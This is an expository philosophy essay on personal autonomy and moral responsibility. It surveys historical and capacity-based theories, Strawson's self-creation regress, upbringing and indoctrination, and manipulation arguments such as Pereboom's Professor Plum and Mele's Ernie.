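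According to Mele, autonomy over a desire can concern how the desire develops, whether a person continues to have it, or how it influences what they do. Alice was autonomous in developing her desire but isn't autonomous in continuing to have it. A sprinter illustrates autonomy over a desire's influence. A spectator's shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to start running. Pranksters have done this to her before, and she has decided to ignore such shouts unless she can see something blocking her path. She runs anyway. She didn't choose to have this desire, but it doesn't undermine her self-government because she keeps to her own policy. Her self-government might be undermined if she judged it best not to run and couldn't control her desire to start.

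To deal with Alice's case, Mele added a condition about the present. A person autonomously possesses a desire over a period only if, during that period, they either can shed it or do not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Alice fails this condition. The cook meets it even if nothing could now rid him of his desire to cook, because he doesn't want to be rid of it.

Christman replied in the same volume of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* with *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), which widened the theory to cover values, character traits and tendencies as well as desires. Christman also suggested that defects of motivation that can be described without mentioning a person's history belong more naturally under positive freedom, the power to put one's desires to good effect. On this view, one could say that Alice lacks positive freedom but remains autonomous with respect to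 her craving. This keeps the theory tidy but conflicts with the ordinary thought that an autonomous person is in charge now, which Christman's later versions do more to accommodate.

Christman admitted that two difficulties remained. The first is that the theory depends on what a person *would* have done, which irrelevant accidents could affect. If the cook had noticed at fourteen that he was becoming like his grandmother, he might have given up cooking out of embarrassment, but at twelve or twenty he would have been delighted. It is hard to see why his autonomy today should depend on which of these moments we imagine. The difficulty is worse for the embryos in Huxley's hatchery, since it is unclear what it would mean for an embryo to attend to its conditioning and resist.

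The other difficulty is that people can feel differently about a trait than about how they got it. Christman gives the example of loving being able to play the piano while hating the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught it. A child who fought that teacher every week resisted the process, so the 1991 conditions seem to imply that the adult's love of playing isn't autonomous. This is implausible if the adult is now glad to play and would be sorry to have given it up.

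### Knowing where a desire came from

Christman later stopped asking whether the person had resisted the process that produced a desire, and asked instead how the person would react to learning about it now. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a devoted revolutionary who recovers a suppressed memory of being tortured by kidnappers. The torture is the only reason she remains so devoted to the cause. If she would disown her devotion on realising this, her autonomy is in question, however sincere she is today.

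On this version, a person's autonomy depends on her attitude to the trait in light of its origin, not on her attitude to the origin alone. The pianist can deplore her old teacher's methods and still be autonomous in loving the piano. Someone who thinks their parents were too strict can likewise be autonomous if they don't reject the character that the strictness gave them.

The fullest statement of the revised theory is in Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes. It concerns a person's basic organising values and commitments. Christman offers the following conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy with respect to one of these:

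- The person is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
- They have a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on their other basic motives.
- If they reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of how it arose, they would not feel alienated from it.
- Nothing would distort this reflection.

Alienation here is stronger than mild regret. Alienated people feel that a trait constrains them as an outside force would, and they want to repudiate it and resist its effects. They also judge that it has no place in any acceptable story of their life. Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter traits they reject in this way, which deals with Alice's case. Imagining reflection under many conditions also makes the hypothetical test less fragile, because the cook's autonomy no longer depends on one bad afternoon at fourteen.

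Non-alienation is a weaker requirement than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, since people can meet it while accepting an unwelcome trait with a certain irony. Quante objects that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation undermines autonomy. If any reservation is enough, the theory is as demanding as Frankfurt's. But if it takes a revulsion so deep that people can't present a settled self to others, the theory is too weak, because many milder conflicts also seem to threaten self-government. Quante would prefer to treat people as autonomous by default and then consider particular grounds for doubt. This sounds like a sensible way to treat other adults, but it still needs an account of which grounds for doubt are good.

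People like Sally pose a more serious problem. Weimer points out that people's reactions to learning where their values came from depend on the values they have now. If Sally learned about the psychologists, she would judge the news by Chuck's values and might well be grateful to them. Beth might likewise thank the dean. Christman had warned in 1991, when discussing a similar test by the philosopher Robert Young, that conditioning could be so strong that people would still identify with a desire after learning its source.

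Christman could answer that implanted values distort reflection. Christman's examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops people from considering other ideas, and schooling that leaves hardly any room for questions. These all guarantee a particular result. But if Chuck's values guarantee that Sally will approve of them, they also guarantee that Chuck will. Treating the values as a distortion only in Sally requires appealing to how she got them, which makes her history decisive before she has reflected on anything. Weimer suspects that only a theory that applies directly to a person's history can distinguish people like Chuck from people like Sally. This objection seems hard to avoid, although the revised test works well for the revolutionary, who still has enough of her old outlook to be horrified.

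### Bypassing

Mele's own theory, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), appeals to history directly. Sane adults have some capacity to control their mental lives. They can assess and revise their values, and identify with some of them on the basis of informed reflection. An influence that gives a person a new value without engaging these capacities bypasses them. Beth's brainwashers do this when they install new values in her without arguing with her about how to live or giving her a month in Ann's office to see how she likes it.

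Bypassing alone does not show that someone lacks autonomy, in Mele's view. The person must also be practically unable to shed the value as a result. This means that their psychology prevents them from bringing about whatever would free them from it, and that nothing else is going to free them. When both of these things are true, Mele says that the person is compelled to have the value and doesn't possess it autonomously, but he allows two exceptions:

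- The person arranged the bypassing, like the botanist who hired the hypnotist.
- The person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support identifying with the value, as long as these aren't themselves unsheddable products of bypassing that the person didn't ask for.

Sally fits neither exception. The second exception is reasonable for a person who gets more of something they already cared about, but it also seems to offer manipulators an excuse. If Beth had sometimes wished for a little of Ann's dedication, the dean might be able to say that he had only helped her fulfill that wish.

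A person can also be unable to give up a value without being compelled. Frankfurt emphasized Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other, and Mele describes a father so devoted to his children that he couldn't uproot his love for them. Neither man lacks autonomy just because he can't give up what he values. Luther presumably reached his convictions through years of study and argument, without anything bypassing his judgment. Mele can treat many religious conversions in the same way. A convert who wrestled with a new faith before accepting it has used the capacities that the storm bypassed in Natalie, though someone who simply woke up with the faith is a harder case.

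Many everyday influences probably bypass people's capacities without doing much harm. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few moderate urges to break the promise, and occasionally he does. Then somebody starts flashing subliminal "snack" messages at him, which produce one such urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of them. De Marco (2022) uses Carl in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* to show that bypassing doesn't by itself remove responsibility. Carl could have resisted, as he usually does, and it hardly matters to his responsibility whether an urge came from the messages or from hunger. The person flashing the messages may still have wronged him.

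De Marco also separates possessing a value autonomously from being responsible for acting on it. Someone who can't get rid of an implanted value may still have enough other values to refuse to act on it, and may then be to blame for not refusing. Mele's later condition for responsibility takes account of this. An agent is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
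2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which the agent did not consent and for which the agent is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, either the agent can't do otherwise, in the sense in which Luther couldn't, or only the newly implanted values contribute to the ability to do otherwise.

Sally satisfies all four conditions, if we add that she had built her kind character herself, while Carl satisfies none. Although the third condition mentions manipulation, Mele means the account to apply to storms as well.

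Weimer noticed an odd gap in Mele's 1995 theory. Alice arranged her own addiction after careful thought, so it didn't bypass her judgment and she doesn't count as compelled under Mele's test. Yet Mele repeats her story, in the book that sets out the theory, as an example of someone who lacks autonomy. Weimer would also require people to be able to recognise when new evidence calls for a change in their values, and to make that change. Suppose that on the night before his hearing, Luther received good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If he had been unable even to take in the evidence, his firmness would look less like self-government. A good history may be necessary for autonomy, but Alice's case is a convincing reason to think it isn't sufficient.

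### People made a moment ago

Some philosophers doubt that a good history is necessary. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with many beliefs, desires and values, and is fully able to shed any of them. She has not yet done anything, and nothing except the magic has acted on her. Mele thinks that if Athena is possible, she could possess her values autonomously and be responsible for the first thing she does.

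An agent created in an instant may not be possible. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. He argued that Swampman would at first have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from past dealings with the world. Mele therefore offers a second example, which he calls minutelings. Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years while exercising their muscles. They then give each body the complete psychology of a real person, including false memories that match the real ones, and it wakes and lives for at most a minute. A minuteling has thoughts by Davidson's standard, since its psychology comes from someone who acquired it in the ordinary way. It could face the same moral decision as that person at the same moment and decide in the same way. Mele says he doesn't know whether it would be responsible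 for its decision.

These creatures are the reason for distinguishing positive from negative historical requirements. A positive requirement demands that something happened in the past, as when drivers must have passed a test. A negative requirement demands that something didn't happen, as when a charity's treasurer must have no conviction for fraud, so someone with no past at all would satisfy it. Athena can't be responsible for her first action if responsibility requires that an agent has already acted and learned from the results, but she can be if it requires only that nobody has recently overwritten the agent's values. Mele's four conditions amount to a negative requirement, and he doesn't add a positive one because he isn't confident that Athena lacks responsibility for her first action.

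Christman's theories are harder to apply to Athena. Her desires never developed, so she can't have resisted their development, and it is unclear whether she would have. The 2009 version is easier to apply, because Athena could learn that she is a minute old and either feel repelled by her values or keep them without concern. If she keeps them, she may well count as autonomous.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive requirement. They hold that people become responsible partly by coming to see themselves as agents and as fair targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that they must acquire this view in an appropriate way, from the evidence. Mele replies with the example of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target of such attitudes. Surgeons change his mind overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often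 does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Phil didn't acquire his new view of himself from the evidence, yet few people would say that this makes him less responsible for helping. The example works because the surgeons didn't change the values that led him to help.

In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), McKenna argued that historical theorists had not discredited views like Frankfurt's. He then developed a historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), though he remained officially agnostic about the debate.

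### First values

Like Athena, real people don't choose the values they start with. Cyr thinks this undermines historical requirements altogether. When a child first does something she is a little responsible for, she acts from a character she has by luck. If she can still be responsible, then having one's character by luck doesn't rule out responsibility. Beth has her new character by luck, in the sense that she had no control over getting it, and Cyr sees no relevant difference between her and the child, so Beth can be responsible for what she does too.

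Mele resists this with the case of Mickey, a nice boy just old enough to be responsible for anything. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he was never responsible for having been nice. Mele points out that Mickey had at least learned from some of the consequences of his behaviour and had begun to shape his values a little. His new values are very different, and he would have been very unlikely to be unkind without the manipulators. This suggests a difference between Beth, whose brainwashers took away values she had spent years working out, and Cyr's child, whose first values replaced nothing.

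Cyr proposes that a person's history affects how responsible they are but can't by itself reduce their responsibility to nothing. The less control people have had over their characters, the less control they have over the actions that result from those characters. Cyr compares this to learning a villain's backstory in a film, which usually makes viewers blame the villain less without excusing everything. A cruel man made kind by a sudden conversion would deserve some credit for his first good deed, but less than someone who had worked at becoming kind.

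This idea seems at least as plausible for autonomy as for responsibility. Beth's enthusiasm for twelve-hour days is hardly her own on the first evening. If she spends ten years questioning it, dropping parts of it and keeping the rest, it may become much more her own, although she would be questioning it with values the brainwashers gave her. Mele's 1995 theory would give a less gradual answer, since it depends on whether she is still practically unable to shed those values.

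A purely negative requirement also helps little with Huxley's Alpha, because the technicians started on him before he had any values to erase or capacities to bypass. He therefore doesn't satisfy Mele's four conditions, and neither does Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a zygote in another of Mele's stories. Mele describes only one way of lacking responsibility, so the Alpha's devotion to his post may fail to be autonomous for some other reason, but not because the hatchery replaced values he already had.

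## Upbringing and the capacity to revise one's preferences

Huxley's technicians shape the Alpha before he has any values of his own, but ordinary parents do the same to their children. A girl who grows up on a dairy farm in a devout family may love early mornings, distrust debt and say grace before meals long before she can question any of this. If she later stops saying grace, it will be because of something else she values, such as honesty about her beliefs, which she probably also learned at home. If a preference needs an independent origin to be a person's own, it is hard to see how any of her preferences could be her own.

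### The self-creation regress

The British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turned this thought into what he calls the Basic Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including their desires and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects.
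3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. Nobody can make a reasoned choice about how to be without already having some preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, people must be truly responsible for those earlier principles, so they must have chosen them too.
6. That choice required still earlier principles, and so on without end.
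7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for how they are or what they do.

Suppose a man with a bad temper decides at thirty to become patient, and succeeds. He tried because he was ashamed of shouting at his son, and he kept trying because he is disciplined. If he learned discipline in the army, something about him at nineteen made him stay and learn it. Each explanation leads to an earlier version of him, back to a small boy whose character came from his genes and family. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but claims that their efforts to change, and their success, depend on what they were already like. Chance wouldn't make the man responsible, because nobody is responsible for random events either.

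Strawson has in mind a kind of responsibility so extreme that, if people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that God could justly send some of them to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. He reports that the argument convinced almost all of his students, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. They may have been agreeing to less than he thinks, since a student can deny that anyone deserves hell and still blame a flatmate for stealing. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some common-sense ideas support the demand for self-creation while others contradict it.

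Robert Kane tries to stop the regress with self-forming actions, "by which we form our character and motives" (quoted in Cushing 2017, *Self made*). They happen when someone is torn, typically between duty and desire, and nothing settles in advance which effort will win. Strawson replies that if a person's existing character shapes the effort and chance settles the result, someone who turns out well is merely lucky. He similarly argues that a self that stands apart from its character and makes the final decision would still decide as it does because of the way it is.

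The Basic Argument concerns responsibility, but Robert Noggle's *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) discusses a similar problem for autonomy. Noggle compares an addiction or an implanted desire to a usurper who seizes power from inside the state, which raises the question of what gives the rest of the mind its right to rule. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Wald traces both this problem and the *ab initio* problem for Frankfurt's theory to the requirement that anything that makes a desire autonomous must itself be autonomous. If a desire gets its autonomy from earlier attitudes, we can trace these back to an infant who has no autonomous attitudes. If a desire makes itself autonomous, the person must apparently have chosen it for no reason, because reasons aren't autonomous and so can't pass autonomy on. An autonomous self would therefore have to create itself before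 it existed.

Christman's theory is hard to apply to embryos, and Wald thinks it is also hard to apply to toddlers. An upbringing could even brainwash a child into valuing only obedience to God and approving of any brainwashing that produces it.

Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, describes Hana, who is in her late teens and feels that her parents and community foisted her deepest values on her. She considers travelling or going to college to become her own person, but any such decision would draw on those same values, and ignoring them seems just as bad. Mortimer's solution is that the self consists partly of other people. The values Hana got from the people who raised her could then still be her own, and she could make an authentic decision by thinking it through with friends and people she trusts. This may suit someone from a happy family, but Hana's complaint is that the people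 who raised her have always controlled her. Mortimer therefore needs a way to distinguish people who are part of her self from people who only control her.

### Growing into autonomy

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, thought the paradox came from imagining that a self is either fully made or not there at all. In a 1980 essay on children's rights, he argued that children help to make themselves from very early on, and that their share in the process grows. At each stage, the self that contributes is a product of outside influences and an earlier, slightly less formed self. A child's taste in books, for example, becomes her own gradually, not on a particular day. As a toddler, she may fuss until her parents read to her more. At eight she picks her own library books, and at fifteen she disagrees with some of what she reads.

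Strawson can answer that a growing share doesn't help if every contribution comes from something she didn't choose. That is true of ultimate responsibility, just as sellers of land can't pass on a better title than they had. But many properties develop from materials that lack them. Wald mentions life, which came from nonliving matter. Fluency in a language is another, since children learn their words from other people and end up saying things that nobody taught them. If autonomy is an ability like fluency, it can develop gradually in a child who starts with none, and the *ab initio* requirement is false.

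In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, David Copp (2007) argues that people can govern themselves without having created the self that governs. In his view, people govern themselves when they live by their values, which are concerns so central that their self-esteem depends on living up to them. Someone who had never lived in a society would probably have no values in this sense, because she would lack many of the concepts she needed and the struggle to survive would determine how she lived. So autonomy normally depends on social influence, even though that influence seems to threaten it.

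Copp contrasts children with Mr Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult and takes on its values. If the members subtly threaten to withdraw their acceptance, they manipulate him and compromise his autonomy. Even without manipulation, he is less than fully autonomous if he fails to notice his values changing, because he was capable of noticing and resisting. But if he notices the change and allows it because he values belonging, his autonomy may be intact. A small child can neither understand her upbringing nor resist it, and she is not yet a self-governing agent whom it could override. Nobody thinks people lack autonomy because they had no control over the biological process that produced them, and Copp sees no reason to treat the social process of upbringing differently.

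This is a good answer to the regress, but it seems to excuse the Alpha's conditioning along with the farm upbringing, because the Alpha wasn't a self-governing agent before the technicians started on him either. But Copp also says that autonomous people can reconsider and change their values. If the farmer's daughter can do this and the Alpha can't, they differ in a way that doesn't depend on either having chosen their first values.

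### What people can do with what they were given

John Stuart Mill made this ability central to the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought it would be absurd for people to live as if nobody had learned anything before they were born, and he wanted the young to be taught the results of human experience. But he thought mature people should interpret that experience for themselves and decide which parts suit their own character and circumstances. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". He compared judgment to a muscle that improves only with use, so following even a good custom merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop it.

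Mill also held that desires are a person's own when they express that person's nature as he or she has cultivated it. This appeal to nature adds less independence than it seems to, because people don't choose their inborn temperament or their childhood. Mill is more convincing about what people can later do with their temperament and upbringing.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe the relevant ability more exactly by dividing responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. They require receptivity to form a pattern that an outside observer could understand and that is "at least minimally grounded in reality", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. A man would fail this requirement if he saw a loss of £10,000 a year as a reason to sell the shop he inherited from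 his father, but not a loss of £50,000.

Fischer and Ravizza set a much weaker requirement for reactivity. The process behind a person's decision need only be capable of leading them to act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise. Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man can react to that reason, but he hardly seems in control when he misses his daughter's wedding next door.

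Fischer and Ravizza were mainly explaining moral responsibility, but Bernard Berofsky applied a related idea to autonomy in *Liberation from Self* (1995). He was interested in inner states that create "barriers to objectivity" by staying shielded from experience and new information. Suppose two brothers learned from their father that banks steal people's savings, and both keep their cash under the mattress. One watches his neighbours use banks for ten years without losing anything, and opens an account. The other sees the same things but feels dread whenever he goes near a bank and always finds a new reason to stay away. They acquired their distrust in the same way, so its origin can't explain why only one of them has escaped their father's influence. How people acquired a belief can still be evidence of whether they can revise it, since terror and isolation are more likely than patient explanation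 to produce beliefs that nothing can shift.

The first brother also got his standards for judging banks from other people. But the account doesn't require him to have chosen them, only that he can use them and can question any one of them by relying on the rest. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts Strawson's argument to challenge even this. If someone's new values follow from their old ones, they are only working out who they already were, and if the new values don't follow, the change isn't their own doing. Callard answers that a value can guide people before they fully have it. For example, someone might take a music class because she suspects there is something in opera worth loving, though she can't hear it yet. This answer describes some adult changes well, but it can't explain a person's first values, because an infant doesn't aspire to anything.

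The capacity to revise one's preferences is less convincing as a complete theory of autonomy for adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy points out that someone could manipulate a person's brain so that everything she endorses is highly responsive to reasons. If the dean's brainwashers had done this to Beth, they would still have replaced values she had spent years working out. Having the capacity now may therefore be enough to make a child's first values her own, but not to make an adult's new values her own after somebody has secretly overwritten the old ones.

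### Having the capacity and using it

The farmer's daughter may still say grace at forty without ever having questioned it. Mill might think less of her, but she may still be autonomous. If people had to examine a preference before it could be theirs, hardly anyone's taste in food or affection for their home town would be their own. It seems better to say that basic autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's preferences, while ideal autonomy involves using that capacity on the preferences that matter.

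A person can also have an ability without being in a position to use it. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is fairly stable and internal to the person, from being able to use it on a given occasion. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be an excellent judge of reasons but too tired to weigh them. Kauppinen's *The Social Dimension of Autonomy* discusses the German philosopher Axel Honneth's view that people can't use their capacities for autonomy without self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem, which they develop through recognition by others. A son whose family has always laughed at his opinions may be able to see what is wrong with the career they planned for him, but not trust himself enough to act on that judgment.

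It is hard to tell whether a person lacks the capacity to revise their preferences or just hasn't used it. In Huxley's novel, most Alphas never doubt the World State, but Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson do, and the authorities send them to live on islands. Their doubts are some evidence that the hatchery doesn't remove the capacity from every Alpha, though the conditioning may have failed in these two cases. How a person thinks about other subjects helps only a little in judging this. An engineer may revise her designs whenever a test fails but be unable to consider that her father was wrong about anything, so it is safer to judge the capacity one subject at a time.

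### The tyrant's son

Philosophers also disagree about what people must be able to respond to. Some, including Christman and Mele, emphasise responsiveness to one's own reasoning, the ability to work out what follows from one's beliefs and desires and adjust one's motives accordingly. Others, including Susan Wolf, require responsiveness to the reasons that really exist. A person can reason well from her existing beliefs and desires and still be unable to see what is worth wanting.

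Wolf illustrated this in a 1987 paper with JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo spends his days with his father, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult ruler he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and on reflection he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. He can also reason from his own aims, since he could notice if a punishment failed to frighten people and choose another. Wolf thinks he still isn't responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to understand that it is wrong.

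In Wolf's view, people are responsible for themselves if they can recognise and correct mistakes in their values, which JoJo cannot do. Wolf doesn't require them to have created themselves, since nobody can meet that requirement. The encyclopedia's notes quote Wolf as requiring an ability "to form, assess, and revise those values" in the light of what is true and good. Wolf was writing about responsibility and reserved the word "autonomy" for the ultimate control that Strawson thinks impossible, but other philosophers have since used Wolf's account as a model for autonomy.

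The example stipulates that JoJo *can't* see what is wrong with torture, but such an inability is hard to establish in anyone. He hears his victims scream and presumably knows that he would hate to be in their place. Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, grew up close to a dictator and later denounced him. Her case is a reason not to infer inability from upbringing alone, though it doesn't show that JoJo could have done the same.

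### Being autonomous and wrong

Wald argues that a theory of autonomy must allow someone to be autonomous and wrong, because autonomy is supposed to support letting people live by their own values even when others think those values mistaken. A theory that requires the ability to see what is really valuable may seem to rule this out by making everyone with bad values unfree. The entry on personal autonomy gives the example of Othello, who kills his innocent wife. Even if he had been too jealous to take in any evidence that she was faithful, he would still seem to be the author of the killing. Berlin's warning about rulers who appeal to people's truer selves applies here too.

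Knutzen replies that autonomy requires an ability, not its successful use. A theory that required successful use might count Adam and Eve as autonomous only if they don't eat from the forbidden tree. If they only have to be able to appreciate the reasons that bear on their choice, they could eat the fruit autonomously. This answer works for people who know that they are doing wrong and people who could have known if they had thought about it, but not for those whose upbringing put the truth out of their reach. Wolf accepts that responsibility may be reduced in such cases, and suggests that slave owners in the 1850s were less than fully responsible because their society encouraged what they did. Many people will find that too generous, especially as some of the slave owners' contemporaries condemned slavery.

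Knutzen also thinks theories that require no insight into values have trouble explaining why ignorance of facts should matter more than ignorance of values. If parents kept all knowledge of medicine from their daughter and she later refused a simple treatment, most people would doubt that her refusal was fully autonomous. It seems arbitrary to have no such doubt if the parents instead left her unable to see that her own suffering matters. This argument is strong, but stronger for the daughter than for JoJo, because she lacks something she needs to look after her own life.

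Knutzen's main argument is that autonomous people are responsible for their choices, so anything that undermines JoJo's responsibility should also undermine his autonomy. But many philosophers distinguish two senses of responsibility, whether an action is attributable to a person and whether the person is accountable for it. Gary Watson thinks it may be unfair to hold people accountable if they lack the necessary moral concepts. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him, since it expresses what he cares about and he is competent at it. If he can't understand why it is wrong, he may deserve less blame, but that doesn't show that someone else is controlling his life. It seems better to describe him as autonomous but possibly less blameworthy. That description doesn't protect him from interference, because the reason to stop him is that he tortures people.

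### Teaching honesty and programming a child

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg's 1980 essay, which discusses the case, defends what he calls the child's right to an open future. Children can't yet exercise many of the rights they will have as adults, so adults hold these rights in trust for them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), in the yearbook *Philosophy of Education*, gives his example of cutting off a child's legs, which would violate a right to walk that the child has not begun to use. In schooling cases, Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood "with as many opportunities as possible".

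No parent could literally keep every option open for a child. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up the chance to become a gymnast, and a girl who tries everything may not become good at anything. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that there is no good case for a distinctive right to an open future, and that the justified claims made in its name can rest on children's interests or on other uncontroversial rights. Having many opportunities is also different from being able to revise one's preferences. An Amish boy who leaves school at fourteen, but argues with his elders and knows people who have left the community, may be better able to reconsider his life than a boy whose school prepared him for many professions and taught him to despise everyone outside them.

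Indoctrination directly impairs the capacity to revise one's preferences. The entry on personal autonomy says that a person whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". This holds even if what she learned is true. A school could indoctrinate children with a correct theory of planetary motion by teaching them to feel sick whenever anyone doubted it.

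But all early education puts some values beyond question for a while, because a two-year-old can't assess them. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008) that a small child's values are authentic or inauthentic only relative to the adult the child will become. They are authentic as long as neither the values nor the way the child got them prevents that adult from being responsible for what she does. Parents may therefore instil concern for other people before a child could agree to it, because she will need it to be a responsible agent at all, but not a fear of disobedience so strong that she can never overcome it. This forward-looking test avoids the regress, but its verdicts depend on a theory of responsibility. JoJo's education fails the test if Wolf is right about him, and may pass if responsibility requires only that he can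 follow his own reasoning.

Suppose two sets of parents want honest children. Neither child chooses to value honesty, and both sets of parents use influences other than argument, such as praise, frowns and the story of the boy who cried wolf. The first parents also explain that people can't rely on liars, and they answer when their daughter asks why she must thank her grandmother for a jumper she dislikes. By sixteen she understands what honesty is for and can judge that it would be right to lie to a violent man about where his wife is hiding. The second parents train their son with punishments so frightening that he panics at the thought of any lie. He would tell the violent man the truth, and he can't seriously consider whether he should.

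The daughter has learned to value honesty in a way that she can understand and adjust in the light of reasons, whereas the son's parents have programmed him to be honest. She may be so attached to honesty that she could never give it up, but this doesn't make her unfree if she can still take in a good reason to make an exception. The son might later recover by telling small lies and finding that nothing terrible happens, and his honesty would then gradually become more his own.

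The relevant difference between the two children is what they become able to do, so harsh methods don't always produce a programmed adult. Wald notes that brainwashing could in principle be used to instil independent thinking. A girl whose parents frightened her into questioning everything might grow up able to revise her values, and she might then conclude that her parents had treated her appallingly.

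## Agents whose preferences were designed in advance

Philosophers have imagined designers who arrange a person's preferences in advance so that the person will one day choose exactly what the designers planned. Parents also shape what their children want, but they can't foresee what the children will do with those wants. Philosophers use these stories about designers mainly to argue about free will, but the stories also test whether the origin of preferences matters, because a designed agent can have every ability that a theory of autonomy might require.

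### From manipulation to determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the facts about the remote past, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world could still be free and responsible, and incompatibilists deny it. Frankfurt, Watson, Fischer and Ravizza offer accounts that suit compatibilists, because these philosophers ask how a person's desires fit together or how well the person responds to reasons, and both could be inevitable results of the distant past.

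The manipulation argument against compatibilism has three lines:

1. An agent whom somebody has designed or manipulated to perform an action does not perform it freely and is not responsible for it.
2. In everything that bears on freedom and responsibility, this agent is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is responsible.

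The argument requires only a convincing story about an agent who meets every condition compatibilists have set and still seems unfree. It doesn't assume that our world is deterministic. A compatibilist can give a soft-line reply, which rejects line 2 by finding a relevant difference between the designed agent and everyone else, or a hard-line reply, which rejects line 1 and accepts that the designed agent is free and responsible.

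### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher who doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires, tells four stories about a Professor Plum who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. In all four, Plum satisfies the leading compatibilist theories. No irresistible desire drives him, and the killing is in character. His desire to kill agrees with his second-order desires. He would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different, and he usually acts morally when those reasons are weaker. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the stories in their original version of 2001, which run roughly as follows:

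1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him with something like radio. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a series of buttons that make his reasoning selfish, and they produce his mental states from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, and in his present circumstances this inevitably leads him to kill White.
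3. Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent or change the training.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. He is just as selfish as before, and his character and circumstances inevitably lead to the killing.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. The second case only adds a delay between the scientists' work and the murder. In the third, strict training replaces the programming and has the same effect more slowly. The fourth removes the trainers, so a compatibilist may object that nobody is manipulating Plum any more. Pereboom answers by replacing the scientists in the first or second case with a machine that formed spontaneously,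 without a designer. If Plum still isn't responsible, the manipulators can't have been what excused him. In Pereboom's view, the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that his action results from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond his control, which is equally true in the fourth case.

Each step is small, but a series of small steps can hide a large difference. The third case is the easiest to compare with real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Harris's life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty, youth detention and prison. Watson avoided suggesting that this history had left Harris incapable of responsible action, but observed that knowing about it makes people ambivalent about blaming him. Pereboom needs much more than ambivalence,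 since someone can pity Harris for his childhood and still hold him responsible for the murders.

### Ernie

*Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes a simpler story from Alfred Mele's 2006 book. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She uses her knowledge of the complete state and laws of her deterministic universe to assemble a zygote in a woman, Mary, choosing its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. At thirty, Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. He deliberates well, judges that the action Diana wanted is the best one, and does it for that reason. In a later variation, she has planned everything he ever does.

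Mele supports the second line of the argument by imagining another deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in Mary at the same moment, but in the usual way. This second Ernie lives exactly the same life. Neither man had any say over what produced his zygote, over the rest of the universe at that time or over the laws of nature. It is hard to see how one could be free and the other not merely because a goddess arranged the atoms in one case and blind forces arranged them in the other. Mele doesn't claim that this refutes compatibilism, but it is one reason he doesn't endorse it.

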